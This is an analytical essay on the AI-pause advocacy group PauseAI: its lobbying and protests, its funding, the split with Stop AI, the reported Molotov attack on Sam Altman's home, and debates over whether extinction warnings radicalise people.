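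In June 2025 PauseAI UK protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI called it the largest AI safety protest ever, and a commenter on *One year of PauseAI UK* put the turnout at about 75. The protest took place alongside the first PauseCon, a training conference that brought about 60 volunteers to London. In August the chapter published an open letter to Demis Hassabis. PauseAI said 60 British politicians from more than ten parties had signed it, and Miller later put the number at 63.

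TIME broke the story, and Miller says its article established that Google DeepMind had not given pre-release access to Gemini 2.5 Pro to the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Whether this broke the commitments is debatable, because they ask companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including by their home governments, and Google is an American company even though its AI division is based in London. The late safety report is easier to criticise, because the companies had also promised public transparency.

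A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI points out the timing but offers no evidence that the campaign caused the change. Two model releases are too few to reveal a pattern, and Google may have had other reasons. The letter may well have contributed, because it made releasing another model without early access more embarrassing. To confirm that it did, someone at Google or the institute would have to explain when and why they agreed on the access.

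Several MPs who signed also spoke in a December debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs discuss issues without passing laws. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. Miller thinks this put the chapter in a strong position to seek amendments to a cybersecurity bill. A commenter asked how he knew this, and how many MPs had used its notes. The commenter also remembered him saying that only one or two MPs had come to the chapter's film screening in Parliament that October.

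### Lobbying by other chapters

On 23 February 2026 PauseAI held a conference in the European Parliament. The Czech MEP Ondřej Kolář hosted it, Stuart Russell was the main speaker, and eight MEPs attended. Afterwards, PauseAI called a demonstration outside to ask the EU to open negotiations for a treaty. About eighty volunteers had come to Brussels for training, and some of them founded a Belgian chapter within weeks.

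PauseAI's leaders disagree about what Brando Benifei, one of the EU AI Act's chief authors, said at the conference. Da Rui and Fournes write that the event led him to suggest extending the Act's code of practice "towards conditional restrictions on development beyond capability thresholds", which would be an important step towards a pause. In Miller's account, Benifei said only that the code could be extended to cover systems that companies use internally. Neither account reports a change to the code.

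The federation ran its first coordinated campaign the same month, for the India summit. Twelve chapters took part, and supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries and collected thousands of petition signatures. They used Activoice, a tool for sending a personalised email in under a minute. The tool gave PauseAI its first real participation figures, but those figures count messages sent, and da Rui and Fournes do not report how any representative responded. They also argue that politicians respect constituents who take the time to work out whom to write to and what to say. Activoice saves supporters most of that work, so it may make their emails less persuasive.

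The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, about 6 per cent of the chamber, on extinction risk. It also persuaded 152 professors to sign a call for the government to support "red lines" for AI. These are substantial achievements for a volunteer group, but PauseAI has not named any vote or government decision that resulted from them.

France has the most developed chapter, with more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. For the jobs campaign, it ran a public survey that Le Monde reported on, and supporters sent decision-makers an estimated 1,000 or more emails. A sympathetic commenter from outside PauseAI, at the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, said the group had made a real contribution to public debate in France, especially through Fournes's appearances on YouTube.

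PauseAI Australia says it has no budget but has met more than 20 politicians and obtained five senators' signatures for a statement on superintelligence. It also campaigned for over a year for a national AI safety institute. The government has since launched one, and one of its three aims concerns catastrophic and existential risk. This is what the chapter wanted, but Britain and other countries already had such institutes, so Australia might have created one without the campaign.

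### Funding

Da Rui and Fournes say PauseAI did all its work from 2023 to mid-2026 on less than $600,000, an average of under $200,000 a year. Its largest known funder is the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. PauseAI announced a grant from the institute in September 2025 without giving the amount. These figures exclude the $200,000 that the institute recommended for the separate American organisation in *PauseAI US* (2026).

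A commenter asked why the Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than PauseAI's own. Fournes replied that the institute spent $17 million in 2024. That is about 85 times PauseAI's average annual budget. He also said prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI, which more money would not necessarily change.

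In June 2026 PauseAI asked donors for one of three annual budgets:

- $300,000 would keep the executive team running and pay for two training conferences a year.
- About $1 million would add directors for operations, policy and fundraising and two regional organisers, and start new chapters in Asia.
- About $3.5 million would pay for five regional organisers, senior lobbyists in places such as Britain and the EU, and PauseAI's first paid campaigns.

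Even the survival budget is 50% higher than PauseAI's past average, because the organisation now has to pay people for work that volunteers used to do. An earlier plan assumed that it could carry on with about €90,000 in the bank. PauseAI has long wanted a policy director. It advertised the post after the 2025 grant, but by June 2026 the post again depended on new money. Without a policy director, the federation relies heavily on other organisations to work out the details of the treaty it campaigns for.

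The central organisation expected its money to run out in October 2026. Da Rui and Fournes wanted a fundraising director so that it would never again be "one grant away from closing". PauseAI UK, the British chapter, costs about £100,000 a year to run, and the central organisation could pay for it only until the end of June. In an appeal for core funding, the chapter said it had about three months of money left and had raised around £13,000 in two months. At that rate it would cover less than four-fifths of its costs.

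PauseAI does not appear to have announced whether it closed the gap. The campaign continued. The listing for PauseAI's *PauseCon London 2026*, a free training event in early September, shows 107 participants. Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* that the French chapter had called a march for 14 November from the American embassy to the Chinese one. PauseAI marched in London a week after that date. But chapters can organise marches with volunteers and their own donations, so this activity doesn't show whether the central team is still being paid.

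### Influence on the United States and China

One commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post thought PauseAI's strategy was close to the best available, but had not donated because the federation does not operate in the United States or China, whose companies build almost all frontier AI. The commenter guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it originated with American politicians rather than Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number. If the guess is right, a donation would do more good in Australia only by influencing politicians there at least three times as much as the same money would influence American politicians.

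Australian volunteers answered that their country is an American ally and a major trading partner of China, and that they cannot lobby Congress anyway. This is a stronger reason for Australians to volunteer than for Americans to donate. They argue more convincingly that a coalition of middle powers could propose terms that neither superpower would see as surrender to the other. One volunteer suggested Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore as members, but da Rui and Fournes concede that PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia.

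This is a serious gap, because political will in several major powers is one of the three conditions PauseAI claims to supply. In the United States, PauseAI depends on an organisation it does not control. In China, the government rarely tolerates independent political movements, so pressure for a pause would probably have to come from scientists and officials, and PauseAI leaves persuading elites to others. Its British chapter has more direct leverage, because Google DeepMind is based in London and Parliament could regulate it.

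### Governments that act without public pressure

The commenter from CeSIA also doubted that politicians need a constituency before they act, and gave the "Fable ban" as a counterexample. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reported in June that the US government had ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Officials feared that the models could be used by Chinese and Russian intelligence services and for cyberattacks (Global Government Forum, *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*, 2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all its customers (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

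"Ban" is therefore a fair description of the immediate effect, but the order restricted who could use two finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. The government issued it on 12 June and revoked it 18 days later, on 30 June, according to Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

Fournes conceded that politicians sometimes act without public pressure. But he argued that a lasting international pause needs organised support because it goes against the interests of a powerful industry and of governments that want supremacy in AI. He added that if voters don't defend a measure one leader adopts overnight, another leader can undo it just as fast. The quick revocation of the order supports this point.

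Still, the episode suggests that national security concerns can move a government much faster than PauseAI has. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that countries agreed to an international moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it, but they reply that the incentives to continue with AI are far greater. That seems right, and it is a reason to think public pressure would help, but security officials may still matter more.

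### Could industry co-opt the movement?

Another commenter passed on a fuller version of the worry about industry capture from a private group chat. In this version, a mass movement creates a "blob" of political will that better-organised interests can take over. This could lead to a badly designed pause that leaves only China developing the most advanced systems. The example given was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the United States created in 1887 to regulate the railways and which critics say the railways later captured.

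A third commenter answered that the example is about a regulator, so it counts equally against any attempt to regulate AI, with or without a movement. Anyone arguing that campaigning is a mistake, the commenter said, would have to show that captured regulations would be worse than an unregulated race. The first commenter replied that the danger may be greater for a public movement than for private diplomacy, because outsiders can take over a movement more easily, but still supported campaigning for a halt.

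Da Rui accepted that the threat is real. To counter it, she relies on a precise demand, sharing power between the centre and the chapters, staying nonpartisan, and training members to spot industry tactics. A director of PauseAI Australia gave an example of members doing this. When he brought a proposal for ethical investment guidelines to a meeting of chapters, a representative who had worked on climate campaigns warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham consortium, as some had done in greenwashing.

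These safeguards do more to protect PauseAI than its cause. The brand licence lets PauseAI expel a chapter that changes the demand, but PauseAI can't stop a minister from calling a weak law a "pause". Someone voters trust would then have to tell them that the law falls short. PauseAI also sometimes supports smaller measures, and its British chapter is campaigning for a law making developers liable for harm their AI causes. Such measures may be useful, but politicians could use them to satisfy many of PauseAI's supporters without agreeing to a pause.

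## Disputes over lawbreaking, violence and public attacks

PauseAI's brand rules apply to its chapters, but its most damaging controversies have involved people the rules don't cover: two activists who left to start a rival group, a man who posted on its public forum, and the director of the separate American organisation.

### Stop AI and the case for blockades

Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner took part in PauseAI before they founded Stop AI in 2024. In *Pause AI and Stop AI*, a Fortune article, Goldman (2026) quotes Holly Elmore, the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, as saying "I kicked them out." She says they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. WIRED reported in 2024 that protesters disagreed about how to stop AI.

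Stop AI also had roots outside PauseAI. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces it to an informal "No AGI" hashtag. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Kirchner led a group called No AGI, which worked with PauseAI to organise the February 2024 protest at OpenAI's headquarters.

Stop AI and PauseAI also came to disagree about whether a halt should be permanent. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, a list of protests on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Stop AI's 2025 demand that the US government shut down OpenAI and any other company building AGI, and ban AGI permanently. PauseAI would let development resume once it was safe.

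Stop AI's tactics follow from how urgent it thinks the danger is. It told supporters that OpenAI was threatening their lives and those of their loved ones, and anyone who believes that may find it reckless to wait years for a treaty. In February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. A few people blocking a door can hardly delay a model's training, so blockades must work mainly through publicity and the courts. That November a member of the protesters' defence team served Sam Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre, which made national news. Stop AI presented the trial as a chance to ask a jury of ordinary people about extinction risk.

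PauseAI argues for staying within the law because its protests can only help to build a constituency if ordinary voters are willing to attend them. Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme from the activist Bill Moyer, who argued in 2001 that a lasting movement needs four kinds of people. Citizens make a concern respectable, reformers work inside institutions, change agents organise the public, and rebels force an issue onto the agenda through defiance. Da Rui and Fournes count PauseAI among the change agents. They add that parts of the industry already portray opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants. If PauseAI looked like a group of rebels, it would lose credibility and make it harder for others to voice the same concern.

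But Moyer also thought that movements tend to stall when one of the four roles is missing, so PauseAI's own theory requires someone to be the rebel. Da Rui and Fournes accept this, and write that radical activists widen the range of ideas that politicians can discuss. The only allies they rule out are those they expect to foster violence or undermine PauseAI's longer-term aims.

Research on other movements suggests that both sides are partly right. In six experiments, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that people supported a movement less when its protests were highly disruptive or harmful. Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) then found that radical tactics by one faction can increase support for a moderate faction of the same movement, because the moderates look more reasonable by comparison. Stop AI's blockades may therefore have reduced support for Stop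 AI while increasing it for PauseAI. But PauseAI benefits only if the public can tell the two groups apart, and they have similar names, overlapping histories and the same main target. Journalists often call both "anti-AI". A PauseAI supporter commenting on Transformer's guide objected strongly to that label, saying that PauseAI opposes AGI, not AI in general.

Stop AI's later troubles made the confusion more damaging. In November 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another Stop AI leader, during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared within days. Callers then told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and the company told employees there to shelter in place. Stop AI had alerted both the police and OpenAI. No attack followed, and Kirchner was still missing in July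 2026.

This supports careful vetting, but it doesn't prove that Elmore was right to expel him, and it is little evidence about civil disobedience. Stop AI forbids violence just as PauseAI does, and it acted quickly when it thought one of its founders had become dangerous. Reichstadter has a long record of illegal protest, but Goldman mentions no allegation that he was violent. In 2022 he climbed a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, and in December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly defying a court order to stay away from OpenAI.

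Expelling someone protects PauseAI's name, but it also leaves that person with fewer people who might talk them out of doing something worse. PauseAI seldom discusses this drawback.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a Molotov cocktail set fire to the top of a driveway gate at one of two neighbouring houses Altman owns in San Francisco. It injured nobody. About 90 minutes later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters.

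Prosecutors allege that he threw the bomb and had travelled to California to kill Altman. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI affidavit behind the federal charges, alleges that he struck the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Officers say they found kerosene, incendiary devices and a three-part document on him. In the first part, according to the affidavit, he claimed to have killed or tried to kill Altman, advocated killing others, and listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction".

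The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, which legally includes incendiary devices. The first carries five to twenty years in prison and the second up to ten, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reported that the defendant also faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder.

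In public, the lawyers have argued mostly about his state of mind. His public defender, Diamond Ward, said he has a history of autism and mental illness and was in an acute crisis. She called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, replied that there was no evidence of mental illness and that he understood what he believed his mission to be.

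Jenkins's position became harder to maintain in July. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the court heard on 8 July that the defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, a California procedure in which a judge suspends a prosecution during treatment. The defence said he had been suffering from acute psychosis but was not seeking diversion for the time being. A qualifying diagnosis does not establish what he intended that night.

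The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, which decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial. There appear to be no published reports of a verdict, so the account of his actions and motives remains an allegation.

### What PauseAI knew about the accused

Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. PauseAI replied in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public chat server on Discord about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. He had no role in PauseAI, attended no events and joined no campaigns. Elmore added that the server was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise.

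According to PauseAI, none of the messages explicitly called for violence, but its moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI did not identify that message in its statement. Goldman quotes a message he wrote on 3 December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which many campaigners could have written about going on a march.

He gave clearer signs elsewhere. The American broadcaster KRDO reported that he had discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" in an online exchange with the hosts of an AI podcast. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of UnitedHealthcare. Stop AI said he had also joined its public forum, where he asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting. Moderators on both forums seem to have reacted reasonably to what they saw, but each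 group saw only part of his behaviour, and a ban on discussing violence does more to keep such talk off a forum than to change anyone's mind.

PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator also began deleting his messages, which PauseAI says is its usual practice after a ban, but stopped when the group realised investigators might need them. Deleting the messages was a potentially serious mistake, and PauseAI deserves some credit for disclosing it. Discord separately banned him for "off-platform behavior", according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

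In its statement, PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", which it says it had always opposed, and promised to keep moderating its forums, but it announced no new rules. This position applies to campaigning and does not make PauseAI pacifist. Its treaty proposal allows military intervention in extreme cases against countries that break the agreement. The two positions are compatible, since many people who oppose political violence accept that governments may use force to uphold a law.

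PauseAI's strategy also gives its members a practical reason not to use violence, however likely they think extinction is. Killing an executive would leave the company, its rivals and their chips in place. It would also make politicians much less willing to associate with the movement or support its proposed treaty.

### Can warnings of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, argues that PauseAI's rules don't address the problem, because apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose even if nobody calls for violence. She cites the 2024 documentary *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity cannot survive AI smarter than humans. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence in the film but is "raising the stakes about doom". She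 also sees the lockdown at OpenAI in November 2025 as a warning that the movement should have heeded.

The document police say they found gives her argument some support. If Moreno-Gama wrote it, he explained himself at least partly by a fear of extinction. But it can't show where he got that fear or whether he would have attacked someone without it, and the defence's account of psychosis makes both questions harder to answer. Many thousands of people have heard the same warnings and either signed a petition or done nothing.

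The warnings also come from AI executives. In May 2023 Altman signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. If talk of extinction makes someone responsible for violence, the heads of AI companies share the responsibility. Weiss-Blatt's better point is that claims of imminent doom are dangerous. People who hear that everyone will certainly die soon may conclude that campaigning is too slow, while a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would give them reason to campaign for years. PauseAI can't honestly stop talking about extinction while its members believe in it, but it can be careful about how certain it sounds.

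Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, distinguishes groups that want to eradicate technology by force from those that want regulation or a pause. He warned that people easily confuse the two, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaigning groups. This answers the claim that PauseAI is an extremist organisation, but it is less of an answer to Weiss-Blatt's worry about what a lone listener might do with a peaceful group's message.

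Lubrano also thinks that ignoring these groups is dangerous. The Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, at first objected to how employers were introducing the machines and turned to violence after nobody listened. PauseAI similarly argues that without organised, peaceful movements like its own, people would still be frightened but would act alone, with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, a Stop AI leader, told Goldman that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

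This is plausible, but the attack is poor evidence for it. Moreno-Gama had access to two peaceful groups and barely took part in either. If the allegations are true, an open forum was not enough to restrain him. A local group that knew him and gave him something to do might have done better, though volunteers may not be able to deal with a psychotic crisis.

### PauseAI US

The attack also caused trouble for Elmore's organisation, which did not run the forum. She was travelling to Washington to prepare a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress, and had to answer questions about the attack as soon as she landed. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared" by the connection.

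Like PauseAI's chapters, PauseAI US combines protest with lobbying, but the legislature it lobbies has direct power over most of the leading AI companies. Elmore, who lives in Berkeley, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and previously worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank. She says her group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages to avoid being associated with extreme views.

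Elmore set out her approach in *The Case for AI Safety Advocacy to the Public*, an essay she published on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2023. It distinguishes between an "inside game", in which people try to influence companies and governments from within, and an "outside game" of public pressure. She argued that the AI safety community was already strong at the inside game but had neglected public pressure, which would complement the work of insiders.

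### Criticising people who work at AI companies

That cooperation has been difficult because Elmore publicly criticises people who work at AI companies, and safety advocates she considers too close to those companies. Her critics in the AI safety community say her criticism is personal and damages cooperation. The defence is that working at these companies is wrong and that people should say so.

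The defence is easy to understand given PauseAI's premises. If a company is building something that could kill everyone, its engineers are helping to build it, even if they mean well. Many people in AI safety have friends or former colleagues at these companies, which makes them reluctant to object. Open disapproval might also make it harder for the companies to recruit, since they compete for a fairly small number of highly skilled people.

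Safety researchers at the companies would answer that less careful people would replace them if they resigned, and that they need access to the strongest models to do their work. Pause advocates can reply that this work also helps the company release its next model. Reasonable people can disagree about the effects of taking such a job.

The critics have a stronger case about tactics. Da Rui and Fournes consider researchers who leave AI companies over safety an important signal to the rest of the elite, and PauseAI's treaty would partly rely on whistleblowers to reveal secret training. Both require employees to trust the movement. PauseAI UK's surge of sign-ups in September 2026 also followed warnings from insiders such as Hubinger. It would be odd to rely on such warnings while treating everyone who could give them as an opponent. But some employees may speak out or resign because somebody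 has made them uncomfortable about their work. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

A campaigner can argue that a job is harmful without attacking the character of the person who does it. This seems the better approach, especially with junior staff, who can't pause AI development on their own. Da Rui and Fournes draw a similar distinction between leaders who race only because they think others will and leaders who are reckless. They want to show the first group that cooperation offers a way out, and to bind the second by treaty.

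### How open should PauseAI be about its American ties?

Critics also want PauseAI to be more open about its early ties with PauseAI US. Da Rui and Fournes begin their post by noting that PauseAI US is "a distinct entity". That is accurate, but they do not mention in the note that the two groups grew out of the same campaign. Elmore was organising protests in San Francisco under the PauseAI name in 2023, and PauseAI included the city in its international protest that October.

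Because they share a name, each organisation is still harmed by the other's controversies. Goldman describes PauseAI US as a separate organisation and, in the same sentence, as part of PauseAI's global movement. If a reporter who has interviewed Elmore describes it that way, donors and politicians will probably find the relationship confusing too. With little effort, PauseAI could publish a short history of who founded each organisation, and when and why they separated. That would also make it easier for PauseAI to say that it is not responsible for what Elmore writes.
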